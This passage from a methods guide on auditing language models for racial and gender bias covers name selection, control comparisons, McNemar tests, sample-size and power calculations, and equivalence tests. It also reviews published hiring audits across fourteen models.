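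Names also signal age. Johfre (2020) tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly suggested an age, and that people were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as white than as Black. People's guesses about age matched the names' true average birth years poorly, so an auditor cannot rely on birth records to match names by age. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five small models which of two names better fitted a sentence. The names' gender and age affected the choice more than their race did. Some of the sentences were about 45th birthdays or starting high school, so the results show that models detect the age a name suggests, but not that they would use it unfairly.

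Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) warn in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* that names may signal citizenship as well as income and education. One of the lists that Tonneau and colleagues used includes Kacper, Vasilios and Avrohom among its white male names and Mamadou and Ibrahima among its Black ones. These names may be distinctive by race in American records, but they also suggest immigration or religion.

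*Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names, and ratings of 336 of those names on 26 social and personal characteristics. Ratings of these characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. An auditor can use the ratings to choose Black and white names that people see as similar in other respects.

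Even carefully chosen names differ in ways unrelated to race, so each group needs several. Suppose these differences make approval rates within a group vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If an auditor picks one name per group at random, the difference between the two names' approval rates has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, even if the groups' averages are identical. Testing the same two names more times would not reduce this, but using ten names per group reduces it to 3 × √(2/10), or 1.3 points, and using fifty reduces it to 0.6.

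### Do different cues lead to the same conclusion?

Tonneau and colleagues made the largest comparison of cues, with 14.8 million prompts. They signalled whether a user was Black or white, and male or female, through first names from three lists, stated labels, and earlier conversations from two collections. For race, they also translated the questions into African American Vernacular English, and a native speaker checked the translations. They tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B, on the medical, salary and legal questions, for a total of nine combinations of model and task.

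In eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured white users, by margins too large to be explained by chance. The same was true of gender in eight of the nine. For each combination, the researchers then took the direction that most cues supported and counted how often individual cues disagreed with it, either by pointing the other way or by showing no difference. This happened in 23 of 71 results for race (32.4 per cent) and 14 of 62 for gender (22.6 per cent).

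The differences were mostly small. Average outcomes for Black users were between 0.92 and 1.08 times those for white users in every case, and with millions of prompts even tiny differences are statistically clear. Llama's salary advice counts as a reversal even though its ratios ranged only from 0.994 to 1.015. The direction found with most cues is also not necessarily the correct one. Lists of names rarely gave the opposite direction, but they made up three of the seven or eight cues in each combination and so helped determine the majority.

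Results from dialect disagreed most often, in six of the nine combinations. Dialect changes the wording of the whole question, and it was compared with standard English rather than a dialect associated with white speakers. OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced the model's largest racial differences. The model may have been responding to the grammar without inferring race, but real speakers of the dialect would get different advice either way.

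The reversal rates come from answers to users rather than decisions about applicants, so they may not carry over to hiring or lending. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using at least two cues and reporting each result separately. The reversals are a good reason to do so, because averaging a name effect and a dialect effect that point in opposite directions would misrepresent both.

### Control comparisons

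Adding any cue can change a model's answers. When Tonneau and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 repeatedly on samples of the medical questions, the share of answers advising care ranged from 72 to 92 per cent across eight conditions, seven with different cues and one with none. Repeating the same prompts changed these shares much less, with a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. An auditor who compares a named applicant with an unnamed one could therefore mistake the effect of an extra line for the effect of race.

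Three controls help to separate these effects:

- **An identical rerun** sends the same prompt again and measures the instability floor.
- **A same-group swap** replaces one name with another from the same group, such as Todd Walsh for Greg Baker. It shows how much individual names matter when the group stays the same.
- **An irrelevant swap** keeps the name and changes a detail that should not matter, such as a hobby. It shows how sensitive the model is to small edits.

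If replacing chess with hiking in a prompt moves the approval rate by 2 points, a 2-point difference between two names could be ordinary sensitivity to wording. The hobbies need as much care as the names, since sailing suggests money and some sports suggest a gender. It is best to use several hobbies. To measure sensitivity to wording, Vedula and colleagues use statements such as "Person A has a blue pen" and also run a version with no added detail.

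A version without any demographic cue can also suggest whether a gap arises because the model favors one group or disfavors the other. But a résumé with no name is unusual, so this version cannot replace a comparison between named applicants.

### What to record

The auditor should save every prompt and reply in full, with the date and exact model version, because a provider can change the model behind a product name. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, report that they used the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 at a temperature of 1, with its reasoning mode switched off. The auditor should also save the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and comes before the user's message. Without it, nobody can tell whether the audit resembles the deployed product.

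The auditor should send prompts for the different groups in random order. If she sends all the white names on Monday and all the Black names on Tuesday, a model update overnight could look like racial bias. She should also record the order of any options within a prompt, since models often favour a particular position in a list.

Refusals and unreadable replies can also create a gap. Suppose the model receives 1,000 applications from each group and approves 500 from each, but refuses to answer 50 from the second group. If the auditor discards the refusals, the second group's approval rate becomes 500 out of 950, or 52.6 per cent, and the model appears to favour that group. Counting refusals as unfavourable decisions gives 50 per cent for both. The auditor should report refusals by group and calculate the gap both ways. Too many invalid replies may make the results unusable. Shafiei and colleagues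 dropped the model Command R7B from their bias results because 91.3 per cent of its answers were invalid.

### A small design

Suppose an auditor wants to compare two groups, using 50 base profiles and ten names per group. She tests 100 candidate profiles to find 50 borderline ones, and adds stated labels as a second cue.

| Part of the audit | Calculation | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot without names | 100 profiles × 10 runs | 1,000 |
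| Check of what the names signal | 20 names × 5 runs | 100 |
| Main comparison | 50 profiles × 20 names | 1,000 |
| Identical rerun | 50 profiles × 20 names | 1,000 |
| Same-group swap | Already in the main comparison | 0 |
| Irrelevant swap | 50 profiles × 20 names, with a new hobby | 1,000 |
| Version without a name | 50 profiles × 10 runs | 500 |
| Stated labels | 50 profiles × 2 groups × 10 runs | 1,000 |
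| **Total** | | **5,600** |

The same-group swap needs no extra calls because every profile already appears under all ten names in each group. To save money, the auditor could run the identical rerun and the irrelevant swap on only two names per group, which would cut each from 1,000 calls to 200. She should still include both groups, since the instability floor can differ between them.

Each profile has 10 × 10 pairings of a name from one group with a name from the other, so the main comparison contains 5,000 matched pairs. These pairs reuse the same 1,000 decisions, so the auditor cannot treat them as 5,000 independent observations when she calculates the margin of error.

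## How many samples does an audit need?

The number of matched pairs an audit needs depends mainly on how small a gap the auditor wants to detect and how often changing the name changes the decision. With a fairly consistent model, detecting a gap of 2 percentage points takes about a thousand pairs, and detecting half a point takes about eighteen thousand. An audit needs more pairs if it reuses a few profiles and names or tests many models at once.

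### Why only discordant pairs show a direction

Only discordant pairs, in which the model approves one candidate and rejects the other, provide evidence about which name it favours. If the name has no effect on the chance of approval, a discordant pair is equally likely to favour either candidate. McNemar's test (1947) checks whether the split among discordant pairs is too uneven to attribute to chance.

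Let *b* be the number of discordant pairs that favour the first group and *c* the number that favour the second. The test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

If the name has no effect, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in only about 5 per cent of audits, so auditors usually call a result above that value statistically significant.

When Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, the model made the same decision about both candidates in 22,628 of 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, it favoured the white name 953 times and the Black name 443 times. Coin tosses would have favoured each about 698 times, with a standard deviation of about 19 (half the square root of 1,396). The white names won 255 more than that, which is nearly 14 standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is 510² / 1,396, or 186. (Gao and colleagues use a version with a small correction, which gives 185.6.)

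The pairs that agree still matter for the size of the gap. Here it is 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, but the same 953 and 443 in an audit of only 2,000 pairs would mean a gap of 25.5 points. With *n* pairs in total, the standard error of the gap is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*.

For GPT-3.5 this is 0.155 points, which puts the 95 per cent confidence interval at 1.82 to 2.43 points.

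With few discordant pairs, the auditor should calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. Four discordant pairs can never be significant, as Bellibatlu and colleagues note, because four fair coins all land the same way 12.5 per cent of the time. Significance requires at least six, all in the same direction. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing model fairness, raised one of its tests from 30 pairs to 50 after such a calculation. Even with 50 pairs, the test could reliably detect a three-to-one imbalance only if about 30 of them were discordant. The protocol's software labels any result from fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample" and does not test it.

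### From the gap to the number of pairs

Auditors usually aim for 80 per cent power, which means that if the true gap is as large as the one they are looking for, they have an 80 per cent chance of getting a significant result. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for comparing two models on the same questions. It works equally well for one model under two names. If *g* is the gap and *d* the share of pairs that are discordant, both written as proportions, the required number of pairs is approximately

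*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *g*².

The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 comes from the 5 per cent test and 0.842 from the 80 per cent power. (The full formula subtracts *g*² from *d*, which removes only about eight pairs.)

In the GPT-3.5 audit, 5.8 per cent of pairs were discordant. At that rate, an auditor needs about 1,140 independent pairs to detect a gap of 2 percentage points. The number needed roughly quadruples each time the gap halves, to about 4,550 for 1 point and 18,200 for half a point.

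Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest gap that an audit of a given size can detect with 80 per cent power: *g* = 2.8 × √(*d* / *n*). For Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs, that gap is 0.44 points. An audit still has an even chance of detecting a gap 70 per cent as large as this minimum.

Without pairing, the auditor would give different applications to the two groups and compare the approval rates. At an approval rate near 50 per cent, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 9,800 applications per group, or 19,600 calls to the model, compared with 2,280 calls with pairing. This somewhat overstates the advantage of pairing, because GPT-3.5 approved 91 per cent of candidates, and at that rate an unpaired audit would need only about 3,200 applications per group. Kotawala compared pairs of models on public benchmarks and found that the paired design typically needed a little under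 half as many questions as the unpaired one.

Common power calculators are designed for unpaired groups, and adapting their output by hand can give the wrong sample size. In Kotawala's example, the approval rates are 65 and 60 per cent and the correlation within pairs is 0.30. The audit needs 1,028 pairs, but a tempting shortcut with three of the five tools he examined gives 515.

For ratings, the variance of the difference within a pair replaces *d*. Gaebler and colleagues wanted to detect a difference of a tenth of a point when chance alone moved each rating by about half a point. If each rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two ratings has a variance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the formula gives 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.01, or about 390 pairs. They had 801 real applicants.

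### How a noisier model raises the number

The required number of pairs is proportional to the discordant share, which varies widely between models. The table uses discordant shares from Gao and colleagues' audit and the share expected from a model that answers at random.

| Model | Discordant pairs | Pairs needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.3% | 450 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.8% | 1,140 |
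| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.2% | 2,980 |
| Coin toss on every case | 50% | 9,800 |

A smaller gap can therefore be stronger evidence than a larger one. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares ways of answering questions about videos, describes a gain of 3.0 points as more informative than one of 3.5 points from the same number of questions, because fewer of the paired answers behind the smaller gain disagreed.

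Gao and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, so most of this discordance probably came from how the models responded to particular names on particular résumés. At higher temperatures, chance adds to it. If a name shifts the approval rate by the same amount on every case, the number of pairs an audit needs is proportional to the instability floor, the rate at which identical prompts get different decisions. Auditors should measure the floor on more than a handful of cases before using it to plan an audit. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated how many cases would yield 25 discordant pairs if the patient's identity had no effect. They got 184 cases using a floor measured on four cases, and 289 using one measured on sixteen.

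Pairing reduces the number of applications an audit needs only by cancelling differences between résumés, so it does not help when every profile has the same chance of approval. For example, if a model approves each application independently half the time, 50 per cent of pairs will be discordant, with one application approved and the other rejected. A paired audit then needs as many applications as an unpaired one.

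Borderline profiles produce the most discordant pairs, but using them can still reduce the number of pairs an audit needs, because a name has its largest effect on them. If a name multiplies the odds of approval by 1.2, as in the earlier example, the auditor needs about 1,900 pairs on profiles with a 50 per cent chance of approval and about 9,200 on profiles with a 5 per cent chance.

### Why repeated calls are not independent evidence

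The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. An auditor who sends one résumé under 1,000 pairs of names learns a lot about how the model treats that résumé but little about how it treats applicants in general.

The usual correction for pairs that share a profile is the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of pairs per profile and *r* is the correlation between their results. Suppose an audit uses 50 profiles, each with ten pairs of names, and *r* is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the 500 pairs give as much information as about 179 independent ones. Adding more pairs of names to the same 50 profiles could never raise that number above 250 (50 / 0.2).

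The correlation is high if the effect of a name differs a lot from one profile to the next, and close to zero if the effect is similar across profiles. Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job posting. Their confidence interval for GPT-3.5 accounts for this correlation, and it matches the one calculated above for independent pairs to two decimal places. But a small correlation can matter when many items share a cluster. Kotawala examined a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. For one pair of models, a correlation of only 0.036 raised the required number of questions from 432 to 13,621.

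Ignoring the problem makes results look too precise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small. Achieving the reported precision would require roughly three to six times as much data.

A cluster bootstrap deals with this by resampling whole clusters. Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 postings at random from their 6,006, with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all. They kept each posting's four pairs together, recalculated the gap, and repeated this 2,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the results formed the confidence interval. The method needs a reasonable number of clusters, and Bellibatlu and colleagues call their intervals approximate when there are about twelve clusters or fewer.

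Resampling postings or profiles does not account for the choice of names, which also recur throughout an audit. A mixed-effects model is a regression that can account for both profiles and names, because it treats them as samples from larger populations and estimates how much each one shifts the decision. A random intercept for each profile allows some profiles to be stronger than others, but the auditor also needs a random slope to allow the demographic gap to differ between profiles. When Vohra and Ravikiran added random slopes, their hiring estimates hardly changed.

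These models can be fragile because each name appears in only one racial group, so the software may have trouble separating the effect of the names from the effect of race. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's analyses, it attributed so much variation to the names that the interval was five times wider than one from a quarter of the data. They replaced the model with a simpler regression with clustered errors.

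No short formula gives the sample size for a design in which profiles and names both repeat. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeated queries about brand recommendations, recommends simulation instead. The auditor repeatedly generates artificial data with a known gap, fits the planned model, and counts how often the model detects the gap. The paper notes that NIST, the US standards agency, also recommends combining mixed-effects models with simulation.

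### More runs, more profiles or more names?

An auditor can spend extra calls on repeating the same prompts, on new profiles or on new names, and each reduces a different source of error. Suppose she uses *K* profiles, *N* names per group and *R* runs of each prompt. The variance of the measured gap is roughly

*F* / (*K* × *N* × *R*) + 2*s*² / *N* + *t*² / *K*.

Here *F* is the instability floor, *s* is the standard deviation of approval rates between names in the same group, and *t* is the standard deviation of the true gap between profiles. The formula leaves out effects specific to particular combinations of name and profile, which average out with more names or profiles but not with more runs.

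The table uses invented values: borderline profiles have a floor of 40 per cent, names vary by 3 points, and gaps vary by 5 points between profiles.

| Profiles | Names per group | Runs | Calls | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 9.0 points |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 10,000 | 4.6 points |
| 50 | 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.4 points |
| 50 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 | 4.3 points |
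| 500 | 100 | 1 | 100,000 | 1.6 points |

The first row is the main comparison in the small design at the end of the previous section. Under these assumptions, that comparison would reliably detect only a very large bias. Running each prompt ten times nearly halves the smallest detectable gap, but running it 100 times barely improves on that, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of names and profiles.

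Individual names may matter less than assumed in the table. Gaebler and colleagues found that they had only small effects on ratings, and when Vohra and Ravikiran left out each name in turn, their main results barely changed. If results vary little between names, adding profiles is more useful than adding names.

The sample size also depends on what the auditor wants to claim. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population those questions represent. An auditor who makes claims only about her 50 profiles and 20 names can ignore the last two terms of the formula, and could then detect a gap of 0.8 points with 100 runs. The result would be much less informative for someone with a different name and résumé.

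If a provider reveals the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", the auditor can use them in place of repeated runs. Miller recommends this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), but advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. At temperature 0, repeating a prompt does little more than check that the model is consistent.

### Testing many groups and models

A test at the 5 per cent significance level gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when the model has no bias. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 51 per cent with 14 independent tests of unbiased models, and to 84 per cent with 36.

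The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent significance threshold by the number of tests. For Gao and colleagues' fourteen models, the threshold falls to 0.0036. Grok 4.1 Fast, with a *p*-value of 0.019, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with one of 0.041, have significant gaps at the ordinary threshold but not at the corrected one.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results the auditor reports as significant. She sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/14, the second with 0.05 × 2/14, and so on. She then finds the last *p*-value below its threshold and reports that result and all those before it as significant. In Gao and colleagues' results, Grok ranks ninth and passes with a threshold of 0.032, while Gemini ranks tenth and misses its threshold of 0.036.

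Bonferroni is the better choice when a single false accusation would do serious harm, and Benjamini-Hochberg is better when the auditor is looking for leads to follow up. Either way, the correction has to include every test the auditor ran. The software package *evalci* (2026) corrects for all the comparisons in an analysis, to stop users from counting only those they want to report. Naming one primary test in advance, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, also keeps the main question separate from dozens of side questions.

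Running many tests calls for a stricter significance threshold, which requires more data. Bonferroni correction for 14 tests multiplies the number of pairs needed by about 1.8, and Kotawala calculates a factor of 2.11 for 40 tests. Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they become significant also produces false alarms. To limit these, Arcuschin and colleagues tested in stages, with a very strict threshold at the early ones. Kotawala found that a test valid at any stopping point roughly doubled the required sample.

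Arcuschin and colleagues' search shows how testing many attributes makes small effects harder to detect. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs, a threshold of about 0.001 and 20 per cent discordant pairs, they estimate that the smallest effect they could reliably detect was 4 to 5 points. Yet the 52 biases they found averaged 3.4 points. Some of these probably came from comparisons with fewer discordant pairs, where smaller effects are detectable. Others may be overestimates, because a true effect below the detectable size usually passes the test only if chance exaggerates it.

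Only 35 of their 52 confidence intervals exclude zero, although the interval for an effect that passes such a strict test should easily do so. The average interval is 5.7 points wide, close to what an unpaired comparison of 2,000 applications per group would give. A paired interval with 10 per cent discordant pairs would be less than 3 points wide. The intervals may therefore ignore the pairing, which would make the results look less certain than they are.

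### How to read a null result

A non-significant result may mean that the gap is tiny or that the audit was too small to detect it. An equivalence test can distinguish the two. The auditor sets a margin in advance, the largest gap she would consider unimportant, and tests whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. At the 5 per cent level, this means checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

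Four of the models Gao and colleagues tested had no significant racial gap. The published counts are enough to run an equivalence test, which here uses an illustrative margin of half a point.

| Model | Gap (white minus Black) | 90% interval | Within ±0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.16 | −0.37 to +0.04 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | −0.43 to +0.15 | Yes |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | −0.52 to +0.20 | No |
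| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | −0.68 to −0.02 | No |

The audit gives good evidence that any gap in the first two models is under half a percentage point on these prompts. It doesn't show this for the other two. If the true gap is zero, an equivalence test needs about 9 per cent more pairs than the ordinary formula gives for detecting a gap the size of the margin. When 5.8 per cent of pairs are discordant, showing that a gap is under 1 percentage point takes about 5,000 pairs.

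Vohra and Ravikiran used equivalence tests to check whether two disparities from an earlier audit of charitable aid also appeared in hiring. The larger disparity in that audit's rankings was 0.067 positions. Their first 150 sets of four applications gave an interval extending roughly 0.15 to 0.20 positions on either side of zero. They disclose that they decided to collect 600 more sets after seeing this result. The combined data ruled out any ranking penalty for Black candidates larger than 0.052 positions. The smallest effects they could detect were 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so those results neither confirm nor exclude a penalty of the published size.

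A very small minimum detectable gap can be misleading. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, Vohra and Ravikiran report a gap of −0.2 points and a minimum detectable gap of 0.47. Five models each judged 12 profiles under ten names per racial group, giving 600 decisions per group. The reported standard error, 0.167 points, is what would result if the decisions differed in only one of 600 pairs. The models apparently made almost the same decision on each profile whatever the name, which suggests that few of the profiles were borderline. The result is precise for those 12 profiles but is weak evidence about candidates near the cut-off.

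Adding pairs does not help when opposite effects cancel out. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which a patient description raised the chance of a decision by up to 10 percentage points. McNemar's test detected the effect 44 per cent of the time with 100 cases and 94 per cent of the time with 300. When the description raised the chance in half the cases and lowered it in the other half, the result was significant only 5 per cent of the time, even with 300 cases. An auditor who suspects such a pattern has to test the relevant types of case separately, with enough pairs for each.

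An auditor can check whether the analysis works by planting a disparity of known size in the data. To plant a 2-point gap in 1,000 pairs, she picks 20 of the second group's approvals at random and changes them to rejections. She then reruns the full analysis and checks whether the measured gap grows by about 2 points. Repeating this with many random choices shows how often the audit would detect such a gap, and may also expose coding errors such as swapped group labels.

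Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 in their triage rankings. They estimated the two largest at 0.48 and 0.19, both clearly different from zero. They estimated the two smallest at 0.08 and 0.03, with intervals that included zero. The check therefore worked for large disparities but not for ones as small as the published 0.067, and they consider their equivalence tests stronger evidence.

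Changing recorded decisions tests the analysis, but not whether the model detected the names or whether the prompts allowed bias to affect its decisions. For a fuller check, the auditor can build the disparity into the system being tested. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) does this with a hate-speech classifier before applying its audit method to a commercial model.

### Pairs and calls for a given gap

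The table gives the number of pairs needed for 80 per cent power in a single test at the 5 per cent level. The first case assumes the same share of discordant pairs as the GPT-3.5 audit and fully independent pairs. The second assumes a noisier model, with 20 per cent discordant pairs, and a design effect of 2. Each pair takes two calls, and control comparisons are extra. With a Bonferroni correction for fourteen models, each model needs 1.8 times as many pairs.

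| Gap to detect | Pairs (5.8% discordant, independent) | Calls | Pairs (20% discordant, design effect 2) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 180 | 360 | 1,260 | 2,520 |
| 2 points | 1,140 | 2,280 | 7,850 | 15,700 |
| 1 point | 4,550 | 9,100 | 31,400 | 62,800 |
| 0.5 points | 18,200 | 36,400 | 125,600 | 251,200 |

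## What have audits found in hiring?

Audits of hiring have found gaps in both directions, most smaller than 5 percentage points. Several audits of models from 2023 found that white or male candidates did better. Most later ones found no reliable difference or a small advantage for women and Black candidates, though some results do not fit this pattern. An average gap close to zero can also hide opposite gaps in different occupations.

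### Early audits

In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, then the most widely available of OpenAI's models, as a recruiter. They took one sample résumé for each of ten occupations, from mechanical engineer to administrative assistant, and asked university careers staff to check them. Each résumé appeared under 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. The model scored every version from 1 to 100, 50 times under each of three instructions, for a total of 48,000 scores.

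When asked only to rate the résumé, the model scored white names 1.1 points higher than Asian names, 0.9 higher than Black names and 0.8 higher than Hispanic names. When asked how likely it was to interview or hire the candidate, it showed no significant difference by race. It scored women 0.3 points lower than men on the interview question, a difference just short of significance. It scored women higher than men only on the hiring question, and only in occupations where most workers are women.

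These differences are tiny, and all 48,000 scores come from only ten résumés, one for each occupation.

The stereotypes were easier to see when the model wrote the résumés itself. Armstrong and colleagues asked it to write résumés for people applying for jobs in the United States, giving it only a name for each applicant. The résumés for women's names had about 16 months less work experience than those for men's names. None of the résumés for Black or white names included work or education abroad, but 15 of the 80 for Asian names did.

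An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, asked five models to write an email telling an applicant the outcome of an application. The prompt did not include a résumé or specify the outcome. It gave a first name and usually a job title and a phrase such as "somewhat qualified". A simple classifier, which did not see the names, sorted about 2.3 million emails into acceptances and rejections.

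Across the five models, the gap between the highest and lowest group acceptance rates ranged from 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Black women had the highest rate in three models, white women in one and Hispanic women in one. Men with Hispanic names had the lowest rate in three. An and colleagues summarise their results as a tendency to favour white applicants, but this describes only some of the models.

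The effect of a name also depended on the applicant's qualifications. Mistral 7B, a small open model, accepted more than 98 per cent of "highly qualified" applicants and fewer than 1 per cent of unqualified ones, whatever their names. Among "somewhat qualified" applicants, it accepted 52.8 per cent of white men and 42.9 per cent of white women, a gap of 9.9 percentage points. The gap averaged 2.3 points across all levels of qualification.

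An and colleagues think employers are unlikely to use a model this way. Their audit shows that a name can influence a decision when the model has almost no other information, but it doesn't show how much a name matters alongside a full application.

### Real applications to teaching jobs

The Texas audit by Gaebler and colleagues came closer to an employer's task. The models read a job description, an applicant's résumé and a transcript of recorded interview answers, then summarised the applicant's qualifications and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The researchers made eight versions of each of the 801 applications, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and other clues. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

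Women received moderately higher ratings than men. Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally received moderately higher ratings than white candidates, although the racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models. Gaebler and colleagues plot the gaps in standard deviations, on an axis marked up to 0.2. If ratings followed a bell curve and half the candidates passed, a gap of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups would make their pass rates differ by about 4 percentage points.

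The researchers then ran variations of the test on GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt, dropped the summary, told the model to follow American anti-discrimination guidelines, and supplied the résumé without the interview. They also replaced the Texas district, which is unusually diverse, with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The model still rated women and minority candidates higher.

Before this experiment, Gaebler and colleagues had applied a common regulatory measure, the adverse impact ratio, to the real applicants. The ratio is the share of one group that passes a screening divided by the share of another group that passes. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, treats a ratio of 80 per cent or lower as a warning sign.

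A rough calculation shows that the ratio was too imprecise to be useful. About 360 of the applicants were Black, 310 white and 80 Hispanic, and 23 per cent of all applicants received the top rating. Suppose the top rating is the pass mark and 23 per cent of each group pass, so every ratio is 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval would still run from about 0.76 to 1.32 for the Black-white ratio and from about 0.64 to 1.57 for the Hispanic-white ratio. Both intervals extend below 0.8, so even equal results would not rule out a disparity large enough to concern the regulator.

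The correspondence audit is more precise than the adverse impact ratio because every application appears under all eight identities. Estimating the ratio equally precisely would take many more applicants.

### Fourteen models on the same test

Gao and colleagues gave all their models the same test, which makes the results easier to compare. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs, from a mix of companies similar to the mix Kline and colleagues had tested. For each advertisement they created four pairs of candidates. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but their names suggested different races. Each model received brief details of the job and the candidate, and answered yes or no to whether the candidate should get a phone interview. A further set of pairs kept race the same and varied gender.

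The table gives the gaps in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured white or male candidates, and a negative number means it favoured Black or female ones. An asterisk marks results that remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of models. The callback rates are from the race test.

| Model | Callback rate | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
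| GPT-3.5 | 91% | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 | −0.53* |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61* | −1.85* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70* | −0.41* |
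| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04* | −0.63* |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60* | −0.67* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01* | −0.84* |

GPT-3.5, from 2023, is the only model that significantly favoured white or male names. Its racial gap in percentage points is almost the same as the one Kline and colleagues found among human employers, but white names received only about 2 per cent more callbacks than Black names, compared with 9 per cent more in the human experiment. Of the thirteen other models, all from 2024 or later, seven favoured Black candidates after the correction, and nine of the twelve with gender results favoured women.

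Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and suggest that models may since have moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that account. Their racial gap went from 2.12 points in favour of white names in GPT-3.5 to 0.61 in favour of Black names in GPT-4o mini, then to almost zero in GPT-5.4 mini, released in March 2026. The gender gap followed the same pattern. But GLM-5.1, the most recent model in the audit, favoured Black names by 1.60 points, more than all but one of the others. The evidence about the earlier generation also comes from a single model.

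They also report that models which favour Black names tend to favour women, and suggest a common cause. In their published figures, the correlation between the two gaps is 0.31 across thirteen models. Without GPT-3.5 it is −0.07, so the gaps are almost uncorrelated among the newer models. Llama 3.1 8B has the largest racial gap but only a modest gender gap, while Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gender gap and no significant racial gap.

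A gap of a few percentage points is more serious when the callback rate is low. Claude 3 Haiku called back only a quarter of candidates, so its gap of 5.80 points means that about 28 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men got a callback. A woman's chance was about a quarter higher than that of an otherwise identical man.

The results for GPT-oss-120b need particular caution. The model called back 13 per cent of candidates in the race test and 45 per cent in the gender test, although both tests used the same job advertisements and prompt. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

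Names may also have affected individual decisions even where the gap was near zero. GPT-5.4 mini made different decisions in about 7 per cent of pairs in both tests, but the differences almost exactly cancelled out. Some may be due to chance or to individual names, and others to biases that run in opposite directions for different jobs.

### Combinations of race and gender

Measuring race and gender separately can understate a bias against one combination of the two. Suppose a model approves 50 per cent of white men, white women and Black women, but only 46 per cent of Black men. The racial and gender gaps are each 2 points, and neither shows that only Black men are at a disadvantage, or that their disadvantage is 4 points.

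VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes a study of five leading models and concludes that employers need to consider race and gender in combination. The US think tank Brookings reports a simulation of résumé screening in which some systems discriminated by race and gender, especially against Black men. That simulation used language models to retrieve the résumés that best matched a job, instead of asking a chatbot for a decision. The results may differ because the two kinds of system use names differently.

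In An and colleagues' email audit, GPT-3.5 accepted 28.2 per cent of Hispanic women, the highest rate of any group, and 24.5 per cent of Hispanic men, the lowest. Hispanic and white applicants had almost the same average acceptance rate, so comparing only racial averages would have missed the low rate for Hispanic men.

### Choosing between two candidates

Employers often have to choose between candidates instead of judging each one separately. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) gave models pairs of people with different backgrounds and asked them to pick one for a welcome outcome, such as a promotion, a loan or a university place, or an unwelcome one, such as a layoff or an eviction. He then swapped the genders and asked again, so each background appeared with both genders.

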